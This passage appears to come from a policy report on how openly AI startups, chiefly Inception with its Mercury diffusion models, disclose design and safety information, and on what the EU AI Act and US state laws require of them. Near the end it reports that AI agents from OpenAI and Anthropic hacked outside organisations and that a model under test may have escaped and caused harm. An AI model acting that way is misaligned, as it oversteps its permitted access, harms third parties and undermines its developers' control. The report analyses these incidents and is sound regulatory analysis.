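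If Mercury 3 is a mixture of experts, a single parameter count would not be enough to estimate its training compute. That compute depends on how many parameters are active for each token, while the total mainly determines how much memory the model needs. Developers of open mixture-of-experts models routinely publish both numbers.

### A faster model, by unknown means

Hiner also reports that Inception used swarms of Mercury 3 agents to improve Mercury 3, and that the agents made the model 16% faster, on top of the improvements by Inception's staff. The text of the company's launch post does not mention this. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) calls the agents' work a form of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. The label is accurate but could mislead, because a single gain in speed does not show that the agents can build a more capable successor.

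What the agents changed matters for safety. If they rewrote the low-level code that runs on the chips, the model's answers should be almost exactly the same as before. But they may have changed the decoding process so that the model needs fewer denoising steps. If the whole gain came from that, they removed about 14% of the steps, since 1 ÷ 1.16 is roughly 0.86. A model that used 50 steps would then use 43 and would have to finalize more tokens at each step. As the arithmetic for "New York" and "Los Angeles" showed, this can change what the model writes even though its weights are the same.

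Inception could settle the question with one sentence saying whether the change affects the model's outputs and, if so, whether the company repeated its safety tests. This would not reveal how the improvement works.

### Where a customer might look for safety information

Inception's page of models and prices, *Build high-performance AI apps with Mercury*, neither includes nor links to a model card, which would be the natural place for safety results. The front page of the company's technical documentation links to guides on setup, prices, features and integrations, but has no entry for safety. Neither the text of the launch posts for Mercury 2, 2.5 and 3 nor the 2025 technical report contains safety evaluations.

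Inception may have run tests without publishing the results. The company offers to help large customers design evaluations, and may share results with them under contract. A small developer that signs up online gets 100 million free tokens but no help designing evaluations.

Inception's *Terms of Use* (2025) is the closest thing to a safety policy. It prohibits customers from using the service for dangerous, fraudulent or harassing activities, misinformation, political campaign material, or "high-stakes decision making involving individual rights". It does not show how often the model would comply with a prohibited request.

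Some of the rules are also hard to reconcile with the products. Inception's terms limit customers to "internal, personal use" and forbid any process that runs while they are not logged in. Yet Ermon advertised Mercury 2 for agents and data jobs "running in the background at volume". Business customers may have separate agreements, but a developer could not tell from the public terms what the model is meant to be used for.

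Alongside Mercury 3, Inception sells Mercury Decide, which answers structured questions with "calibrated probabilities" so that a customer can pass the uncertain cases to a person. When a calibrated model gives an answer a probability of 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. This is a useful safety feature if it works, but the models page contains no measurements of calibration. Under the rule on high-stakes decisions, a customer can probably use the product to sort complaints, but using it to sort applications for housing or credit may break the terms. A short list of intended and excluded uses would make this clearer.

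Inception's terms also make outside testing legally uncertain. They forbid customers from submitting harmful material, collecting content by automated means, or reverse engineering the service's "underlying ideas or information", with no exception for safety research. A researcher who sent thousands of harmful prompts to measure how often Mercury refuses could be breaking several of these rules.

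### Settings and retired versions

Third parties sometimes document more about decoding than Inception's launch posts do. LiteLLM, a tool that lets a program call models from many companies, lists the options Inception's service accepts. A customer can choose one of four levels of reasoning effort, from "instant" to "high", and ask for the lowest possible delay. Another option streams the intermediate denoising steps, so the customer can watch the drafts change.

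Inception deserves credit for the last option, since few sellers of language models offer anything like it. A record of the drafts could help show whether a refusal appeared early and then vanished, as Wang and colleagues found in LLaDA. The record would be more useful if Inception also explained what the drafts contain, such as whether they include candidates the sampler discarded.

The other options make test results harder to interpret. If a company reports one safety score for Mercury, readers can't tell whether it applies at "instant" or "high", or whether the low-delay option was on. Inception's models page compares Mercury 3 with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 at their "medium" settings. Inception could easily specify Mercury's settings too when it reports safety results.

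Startups also withdraw old versions quickly. Inception closed Mercury 2.5 to new users 41 days after launching it, when it released Mercury 3. Most existing customers lost access on 15 November 2026, after 68 days, although enterprise customers keep it under their agreements. A careful safety study can easily take longer than that. By the time researchers publish it, other groups may be unable to repeat the experiments, and most customers will be using a different model.

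### Cloud catalogues add little

Many businesses buy models through a cloud provider instead of from the developer, and might expect the provider to have checked them. Microsoft Foundry's *Inception* lists two Inception models in Microsoft's catalogue. The entry for the newer one, Microsoft Foundry's *Mercury-2*, covers its speed, features, limits on text length and availability, but its description contains no safety results. The entry for the first Mercury is similar, but it describes the model as small, which is more than Khanna and colleagues wrote about its size.

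Amazon offers a safety tool rather than safety information. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Mercury foundation models from Inception Labs are now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) lists Bedrock Guardrails among the features available with Mercury. Guardrails are filters that customers set up to block certain requests and answers. They may prevent harm, but customers still need to know how the model behaves without them to decide how strict the filters should be.

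Amazon's customers can also choose the type and number of machines that run the model. If Inception's decoding engine adapts to the available hardware, as it does to demand, test results from Inception's own service may not apply to the model on Amazon's. Neither company has published a comparison of the two.

Baseten, a smaller provider, lists suggested uses for Mercury 2.5 and links to the launch post, documentation and terms from Inception, the model's developer. Customers who follow these links to look for safety results reach only Inception's own pages.

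### What outsiders have tested

Artificial Analysis has continued to test Inception's models. Its *Mercury 2.5* gives the model 12 points on an index built from ten tests of knowledge, reasoning and practical work, just below the median of 13 for comparable models. Artificial Analysis measured the model's speed at 770 tokens per second, about 30% less than the 1,107 Inception had announced but far above the median of 109. A company can measure speed under ideal conditions, whereas Artificial Analysis measures the service customers get, so the difference does not show that Inception exaggerated.

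The results for Mercury 2 are less stable. In one version of Artificial Analysis' summary page for the company, *Inception*, Mercury 2 scores 11 points and runs at 455 tokens per second. In another, it scores 14 points and runs at 794 tokens per second. Mercury 2.5 scores 12 points in both, which puts it one point ahead of Mercury 2 in the first version and two points behind in the second. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises its index, which could explain the change in Mercury 2's score. Neither version confirms the 40% improvement that Ermon reported, but he may have used different tests.

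The speed could have changed because Inception used newer chips, had fewer customers at the time, or changed the decoding settings. Only a change in the settings would be a reason to repeat a safety test, but an outsider who sees only the speed cannot tell which of these happened.

Artificial Analysis also tests how often models make up facts, with a test that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. This matters to a business that uses a model to answer customers' questions. But none of the tests listed for Mercury 2.5 measures whether the model refuses harmful requests or resists attacks. The day after Mercury 3's release, Constantin wrote that no outside group had yet published any test of it.

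| | Mercury Coder (2025) | Mercury 2 (February 2026) | Mercury 2.5 (September 2026) | Mercury 3 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | General diffusion loss, without the weighting | "Diffusion", no formula | "Diffusion", no formula | "Diffusion", no formula |
| Decoding | Parallel refinement from noise; number of steps not given | Parallel refinement over "a small number of steps" | Adjustable reasoning; number of steps not given | Number of steps not given |
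| Size | Two sizes, no parameter counts | Not given | "Largest" diffusion language model, no count | Over 40 times Mercury 1, no count |
| Training data | Trillions of tokens from web crawls and curated datasets | Not given | Customer feedback and failures guided training; no amounts | Not given |
| Safety evaluations | None in the technical report | None in the launch post | None in the text of the launch post | None in the text of the launch post |
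| Outside tests | Coding and speed | Capability and speed | Capability, made-up facts and speed | None by 20 October 2026 |

### Other companies with unusual designs

AI21 disclosed more about its first hybrid model. In the 2024 paper *Jamba*, Lieber, Lenz and colleagues report that the model has 52 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. They also describe the order of the layers, with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, a type of state-space layer. They are about as vague as Inception about training data, mentioning only an in-house collection of web text, books and code.

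Lieber and colleagues also compared the hybrid with smaller test models that used only attention or only Mamba layers. The pure Mamba model did badly on some tasks because it often didn't follow the format specified in the prompt. For instance, it answered "Very Good" when, based on the examples, it should have answered "Positive". The hybrid did not have this problem. The experiment was not about safety, but buyers of a new architecture need this kind of evidence because it isolates a change in behaviour caused by the design.

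AI21 released this first Jamba as a base model, without safety training, and warned people not to use it in products without further work. The warning was brief and took little effort to write, and developers could see from it exactly what they still had to do. For the later Jamba 1.5 models, AI21 described the principles behind their behaviour and reported one test of toxic language and one of truthfulness. Both are safety evaluations in a loose sense, but neither measures how well the models resist deliberate misuse.

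AI21 also tested whether Jamba 1.5 could find and combine facts in texts of up to 256,000 tokens. The same method would work for the main safety question about hybrids, which is whether they still follow an early instruction after a long text. A tester could put a safety rule at the start of a long text and a request that breaks it at the end, then measure how the refusal rate changes with the distance between them.

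Liquid AI, an American startup, sells small models that run on phones and laptops. Its LFM2 family combines attention layers with short convolutions, which mix information only between neighbouring tokens. The company has published the models' parameter counts, the layout of their layers and the amount of training data, which was ten to twelve trillion tokens. Its model cards also recommend decoding settings, including how random the choice of each token should be.

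DiffusionGemma is the closest comparison with Mercury because Google also trained it for diffusion. Google released the weights without a white paper, so outsiders such as Gao had to reconstruct parts of the design, and they cannot identify the training data from the weights. Google left out some of the same explanations as the startup behind Mercury, but by releasing the weights it let people work out many of the answers themselves.

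AI21, Liquid AI and Google all released weights, so they gave up little by publishing parameter counts. Inception keeps its weights private, so it has more to decide about what to disclose. In this small sample, whether a company releases its weights explains what it discloses about model size and decoding better than the company's size does. It does not explain what companies disclose about safety evaluations, which they have to run and publish separately either way.

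### Do small companies disclose less?

The best evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score AI companies on how much they disclose. For the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. The indicators cover how a company built its main model, what the model is like, and how people use it. The average score was 40.69 out of 100.

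| Company | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |

Small companies appear near both ends of the table. Writer and AI21, which sell language models to businesses, came second and third. Mistral, a French startup, and Midjourney, which makes image generators, were near the bottom. Those four average 42.5 points. The five established technology companies, IBM, Google, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba, average 46.4, but only 34.3 without IBM. The averages mean little with so few companies. Still, Writer and AI21 scored about twice as high as OpenAI, which suggests that a lack of staff or money doesn't prevent disclosure.

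AI21 also shows how quickly a small company can disclose more. It scored 25 in 2023, 75 in 2024 and 66 in 2025. The 50-point rise in the first year suggests that AI21 already had much of the information but had not published it. The indicators were revised for 2025, so part of that year's drop may come from harder questions. The average for all the companies fell further, from 58 to about 41.

Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored higher than those for which the researchers gathered public information. This may be because companies that are already open are more willing to take part, in which case asking for a report achieves little. Or specific questions may lead companies to publish facts they would not have thought to include in a launch post. AI21's rise fits the second explanation better, but one company is not enough to tell which is right.

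DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all scored below the average, even though they have released the weights of major models. The researchers found that companies were most secretive about training data, training compute and the effects of their models after release, none of which a user can learn from the weights.

The index is less informative about new architectures. None of the 13 companies is a startup that sells diffusion language models, and Google's score is not specific to DiffusionGemma. The indicators were also designed with conventional models in mind. The original 2023 list includes a model's training objective, architecture and size, and the time and computing power it needs for a task. It has no indicator for the order of decoding, the number of steps or the settings that customers can change. This gap matters little for a model that writes one token after another, but a company with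 a diffusion model could earn the points for its objective and architecture without disclosing how many tokens the model fills in at each step.

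## What must a startup report under the EU AI Act?

Inception's public documents omit Mercury 3's parameter count, its number of denoising steps and any safety results. The EU AI Act requires companies to document some of this information, but mostly for officials, who must keep it confidential. Companies must give customers less information and tell the public almost nothing about how a model works.

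These duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models. They took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. For models already on the market at that point, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If Inception sells in the EU, the later deadline applies to Mercury Coder but not to Mercury 2, 2.5 or 3.

### Which models count

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its ability to do a wide range of tasks competently. This is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can either generate language (including speech and computer code) or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model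 with one billion parameters on a large amount of data.

The test is only indicative. A speech-transcription system trained with 10^24 FLOP meets it but is not a general-purpose model, because it does only one job. An unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if its training compute is below the threshold.

The Act covers any startup that offers its model in the EU, including through an online service or a cloud provider, wherever the startup is based. A startup based outside the EU must first appoint a representative there. The Commission's guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission follows its guidelines when it enforces the Act, so ignoring them would be risky.

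### Estimating training compute

As a formula, the rule of thumb for Transformers is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

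For a model with 8 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens, this gives

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, so it probably counts as a general-purpose model. Its training compute is about 1/42 of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and imposes much heavier duties. A model trained on the same data would need about 333 billion parameters to reach that level.

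The Commission accepts an estimate that the company believes is accurate to within 30%. Here that means a range of about 1.7 to 3.1 × 10^23, all of which is still above the lower threshold.

The formula can mislead for newer designs:

- **Mixtures of experts.** N should count only the active parameters. For AI21's first Jamba, using the total instead would overstate the compute more than fourfold.
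- **Looped models.** A model that applies its layers twice does about twice the work with the same parameters. With 3 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the line. The true figure for a looped model would be about 1.4 × 10^23, which is above it.
- **Diffusion models.** The network processes every token in a text, but the loss counts only the masked ones, on average about half. Someone who counted only those would get half the true figure. A developer can also reuse a text many times with different masks, and D has to include every repetition.

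A company can avoid these problems by measuring its hardware use instead. It multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' maximum speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission allows either method, and the hardware method works for any architecture.

Outsiders can't use either method without the company's help. They don't know how many chips the company used, and for a model like Mercury 3, the parameter count, N, is also secret.

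### Converting someone else's model

A startup can also turn an existing autoregressive model into a diffusion model, as Dream's developers did with Qwen2.5. The Commission generally treats a company that modifies another company's model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

Suppose a startup takes the 8-billion-parameter model from the example and trains it for diffusion on another trillion tokens. This takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of the original compute, so the startup would normally not count as a provider and would have no duty under these rules to document the change, even though it had replaced both the training objective and the decoding process.

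The result can be different if the startup doesn't know and can't estimate the original model's training compute. For a model without systemic risk, the limit is then a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The same conversion uses more compute than that, so the startup would count as a provider and would have to document its modification and the new training data.

The one-third rule leaves a gap for new architectures. It is based on the idea that a large amount of further training signals an important change, but the experiments on diffusion models suggest that a conversion can change how a model refuses requests with relatively little training. The Commission describes the rule as indicative and could still decide that a particular conversion had changed a model's capabilities enough to count.

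### What the company has to write down

The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises the four main duties that Article 53 of the Act gives providers. Providers must keep a technical file for the authorities, give information to downstream developers, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Only the summary has to be public, and it covers the data rather than the model's design.

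The European Union's *Annex XI* sets the minimum contents of the technical file, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data, training compute and energy use. The company must also explain "what the model is designed to optimise for", which covers the training objective.

Downstream developers are entitled to less information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the architecture, the number of parameters, the intended tasks and some information about the data, but not the training objective or any evaluation results.

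In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, to help companies meet these duties. Its *Model Documentation Form* puts both sets of information in one document and marks who may see each item. In the table, "authorities" means national regulators and the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

| Field | Suggested length or precision | Who can see it |
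|---|---|---|
| Name, release dates and any models it is based on | None given | Authorities and downstream developers |
| Architecture | 20 words | Authorities and downstream developers |
| Main design choices and the reasons for them | 100 words | Authorities |
| Types of input and output | Tick boxes | Authorities and downstream developers |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | AI Office; others see only a range |
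| Intended or prohibited uses | 200 words | Authorities and downstream developers |
| Products the model is or isn't suitable for | 300 words | Authorities and downstream developers |
| Integration instructions, hardware and software | 100 words each | Downstream developers |
| Training process, including what the model is optimised for | 400 words | Authorities |
| Reasons for the main training choices | 200 words | Authorities |
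| Types and sources of data | Tick boxes | Authorities and downstream developers |
| Cleaning and processing of data | 300 words | Authorities and downstream developers |
| How the company obtained data and screened it for illegal content and bias | 200 to 400 words per item | Authorities |
| Training compute | Two significant figures for the AI Office, order of magnitude for national regulators | Authorities |
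| Training time and energy | Figures or ranges | Authorities |
| Compute needed to run the model on a sample task | Two significant figures | Authorities |

The form also covers licences, distribution channels and the acceptable use policy. A company that followed all the suggested lengths would write about 3,000 words, which even a small startup can manage.

Companies that sign the Code promise to give downstream developers their part of the information without waiting for a request, but the authorities have to ask for theirs. According to Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, each request from the authorities must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. Signatories also keep old versions of the file until ten years after the model's release. This would help investigators with a model such as Mercury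 2.5, which most customers could use for only 68 days.

The split between the audiences matters most for the training objective. The form gives "a transformer architecture" as an example answer to the architecture question. A company with a diffusion model could truthfully write the same thing, since a diffusion model can run on an ordinary Transformer. A downstream developer would then not learn from the form that the model fills in blanks instead of predicting the next token. That explanation belongs under the training process, which only the authorities can see.

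Downstream developers also get less detail about a model's size than Annex XII seems to require. The annex refers to the "number of parameters", but the form gives developers only a range, such as 15 to 50 billion or 100 to 500 billion. It has no separate entry for active parameters, so developers can't tell how much of a mixture-of-experts model runs for each token.

### The missing field for decoding

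None of the fields covers the decoding process directly. A company can complete the form without giving the order in which its model fills in tokens, the number of denoising steps, the remasking rule, or the settings customers can change. These choices can affect how often a diffusion model gives harmful answers.

The closest field on the form is the compute needed to run the model on a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. The form lists it under energy use, but it would also reveal something about decoding.

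For example, an autoregressive model with 8 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP for 100,000 tokens. Suppose a diffusion model of the same size works in blocks and processes every position in the current block at each step. With 64 steps per block, it needs about 64 times as much compute, or 1.0 × 10^17 FLOP; with 16 steps, it needs about 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP. The AI Office also receives the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, so it could roughly estimate the average number of steps.

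This calculation leaves out the compute used to read the prompt and treats all the parameters as active. It also gives an average for only one task. It would not show whether the company uses fewer steps when demand is high, or which tokens the sampler keeps. The figure could stay the same even if the company changed its remasking rule.

Downstream developers don't receive this figure, but they can ask for more information. Signatories promise to provide it, normally within 14 days, when it is necessary to understand the model's capabilities and limits. A developer could reasonably ask how many steps the service uses and whether the number varies. But the developer has to know enough about diffusion to ask, and the company could still refuse to reveal a trade secret.

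Adding one field of about 100 words to the form could close most of this gap. The field would describe how the model produces its output, which settings can change, and who can change them. The company could also put this information in the integration instructions, which downstream developers already receive, but nothing in the form prompts it to do so.

### Do evaluation results have to be in the file?

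The Act is unclear about whether a startup must report evaluation results for a general-purpose model without systemic risk. Article 53 requires the technical file for every general-purpose model to cover its "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption. But the part of Annex XI that applies to every provider doesn't list evaluation results. They are listed only in the part for models with systemic risk, along with the evaluation criteria, the methods and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

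Every company probably has to include the results of the evaluations it carried out, since Article 53 introduces the annex as a minimum. The annex then adds detailed requirements for the most powerful models. A narrower reading, in which only companies with systemic-risk models have to document their results, would make the words in Article 53 nearly meaningless for ordinary models.

In practice, the Code follows the narrower reading. Its form has a field for the amount of testing data the company used but none for the scores. Oliver and Bommasani note that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office can also request additional information, including test results. A signatory could reasonably believe that the completed form is enough, though, because the Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance.

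Even under the broader reading, an ordinary provider would not have to run any safety evaluation, because the Act requires model evaluations and adversarial testing only for systemic-risk models. A startup below that level could test its model's speed and coding ability, put those results in the file, and include nothing about how the model handles harmful requests. If it did run safety tests, it would not have to show the results to customers or the public.

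### Models with published weights

A company does not have to prepare the technical file or the information for downstream developers if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the architecture and the model's use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models.

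To qualify for the open-source exemption, a company must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, as well as publish its weights. A licence that allows only research, or that requires large companies to pay, does not meet this condition. A company also loses the exemption if it offers the model only through its own paid service.

In one respect, the exemption requires more openness about decoding than the form does. The Commission expects the public information to cover the model's capabilities and limits and, where relevant, how to configure it for its intended uses. For a diffusion model, that could reasonably include the number of steps and the remasking rule. A company that keeps its weights secret has no equivalent duty to tell the public, although its model is much harder for outsiders to examine.

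A company that uses the open-source exemption must publish information about its model's architecture, but it doesn't have to keep documentation of the training process. This can leave the training objective undisclosed. For example, Dream and Qwen2.5 have the same architecture but different training objectives, so information about the architecture alone wouldn't show how they differ.

### Small companies and trade secrets

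Annex XI requires information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". This wording lets the authorities expect less detail about a small, low-risk model. "Size" here means the size of the model, so a ten-person startup with a large model can't rely on this wording. The introduction to the Act calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply, but the form has no short version for them.

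Article 78 of the Act protects trade secrets by requiring officials who receive information from the file to keep it confidential and store it securely. A startup can therefore explain its loss function to the AI Office without revealing it to competitors, which weakens one common argument against disclosure. But confidentiality also means that researchers can't check what the company told the authorities, and customers can't learn from it.

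### When a smaller model gets the heavier duties

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. To do so, it must find that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones or has a comparable impact.

This power is useful for new architectures, since a more efficient design could reach the same capabilities with less compute. The bar for designation also rises as the leading models improve. Mercury 2.5 scored just below the median for comparable models in Artificial Analysis' tests, so it looks unlikely to be designated on capability alone.

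A designated company must follow the rules for systemic-risk models as soon as it learns of the decision. These rules require it to evaluate the model, carry out adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. After six months, it can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only if it gives new reasons.

A company that expects to cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this, even if training has not finished. It can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission strongly advises companies that do so to describe the architecture and training techniques. Safeguards don't support this argument, because the Commission treats a model with strong safeguards as still posing a systemic risk, one that the company is managing.

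### Who has signed the Code

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories. They include large American companies, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic, and smaller developers, such as Mistral, Writer, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency rules.

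Inception, AI21, Liquid AI and Pathway are not on the European Commission's list of signatories. The list had 28 names in April. By September, eight of those were gone and one had been added, but the page doesn't explain why.

Companies that haven't signed the Code have the same legal duties. They have to explain to the AI Office how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. The Commission also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For a small startup, completing the form may therefore be less work than designing an alternative.

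Signing the Code does not reliably indicate how much a company tells the public. Mistral signed it but came near the bottom of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, while AI21, which is not on the list of signatories, came third. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing parts of the form.

### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the main duties for general-purpose models. The law firm DLA Piper also concludes that the rules for these models remain in place.

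The new law simplifies small and medium-sized companies' paperwork for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring, but not the technical file for a general-purpose model.

The amendments also removed the Commission's power to turn the Code into a generally valid set of rules. The Commission must now publish its assessment of whether the Code is adequate. Companies can still use the Code to show compliance, but following it does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

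A less prominent change could affect startups more. Companies that build high-risk systems must agree in writing with their suppliers on what information and technical access the suppliers will provide, and the revised wording explicitly includes suppliers of AI models. For example, a hiring company that used a startup's diffusion model could ask the startup for the decoding settings and a way to test them. But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses of this kind until 2 December 2027.

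### Enforcement so far

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models, order a company to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Commission can also evaluate models before release.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage matters only when turnover is above €500 million, so the maximum for a startup is €15 million, which could be more than its annual revenue. The Commission can set a lower fine and may take a company's commitments under the Code into account.

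The first publicly reported use of these powers involved large companies. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient. It sent both companies requests about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

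Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. The hacks raise the question of whether that exclusion still applies when a model under test gets out and causes harm. In December, the Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (ΚΥΠΕ, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic and OpenAI were likely to face EU investigations.

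None of these reports mentions a fine, or a request to a startup about an unusual architecture, though the AI Office may have made such requests privately. The Act also gives downstream developers the right to complain to the Office about a model provider that breaks the rules. A company that had built its product on a diffusion model and could not get the information in Annex XII would have grounds to complain.

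## What do US and other laws require, and do their size thresholds suit new architectures?

American law has no equivalent of the EU's technical file. Existing rules come mainly from the states, and the most demanding apply only to models much larger than most startups train. Take again the model with 8 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens, which took 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Suppose a small Californian startup trained it as a diffusion model and sells access to it online.

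### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes.

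A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. The developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, and the model's languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its published safety framework. Catastrophic risk means the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a biological weapon attack.

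Neither list includes the training objective, the decoding process or the number of parameters. A large company could release a diffusion model and comply in full without mentioning diffusion. Companies may also redact trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The startup would not have to publish anything under SB 53. Its training compute is about 1/417 of the law's threshold, and with the same training data it would need a model of 3.3 trillion parameters to reach it. Higher revenue would make no difference, because the revenue test applies only to companies that already qualify as frontier developers.

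The law is harder to apply to a startup that converts someone else's very large open model into a diffusion model. The converted model could count as a frontier model, since the total computing power includes the original training run. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use", and a conversion might take only a small fraction of 10^26 operations. On that reading, the startup would have no duty to report on the converted model, even though it would be a frontier model with a new training objective and decoding process.

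California's legislature deliberately left out small companies. Its findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledge that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that this may require another law.

### New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

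MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the original version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that had passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The final version drops the cost test and copies California's definition of a frontier model. It also defines a large developer by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended text from the New York State Senate matches California's law on the revenue threshold, $500 million, and on the contents of the transparency report.

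New York's law differs from California's mainly in enforcement. Frontier developers in New York have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large frontier developers must also register with a new state office and pay a share of its costs. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration opened in November and that the attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law. Only large frontier developers can be fined, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with a frontier model and $100 million in revenue would have to publish a transparency report, but the section on fines would not apply to it.

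The new office can also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, which it could use to ask frontier developers how their models generate text. These requirements would not cover the startup, because the act applies only to frontier models.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that requires large AI developers to have an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (DLA Piper, 2026). An auditor could learn details of a model's design that no public report contains, but a law for large developers is very unlikely to cover this startup.

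### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 does apply to the startup, because it covers anyone who designs, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, with no minimum for compute, revenue or staff. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists three narrow exemptions, for systems used only for security, only for flying aircraft, or only by federal bodies for defence.

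The developer must post a summary of its training data on its own website before it releases the system to Californians, even if the system is free. The twelve required topics have stayed the same since California re-enacted the section, as AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) shows:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
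- the number of data points, which can be a range
- the types of data
- whether any of it is protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it contains personal information
- whether it contains aggregate information about consumers
- whether and why the developer cleaned or modified it
- when it was collected
- when the developer first used it
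- whether the developer used synthetic data

The startup could write that it used about 5 trillion tokens of web pages, licensed books, public code and synthetic text, collected between 2019 and 2026. It would add that some of the text is copyrighted, that some contains personal information, and that it removed duplicates and spam. If it also filtered out instructions for making weapons, it would report that under cleaning, which makes cleaning the topic most relevant to safety.

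Readers could still learn little about the model's size from the summary. The law does not define a data point for ordinary text, so the startup could count either tokens or documents. If a typical document has 1,000 tokens, the two counts differ by a factor of a thousand. The number of data points also doesn't show how often the developer reused each text with different masks.

The law also doesn't require the startup to mention masks or denoising steps. The training program hides tokens temporarily as it runs and leaves the dataset unchanged, so it seems strained to argue that masking "modifies" the data.

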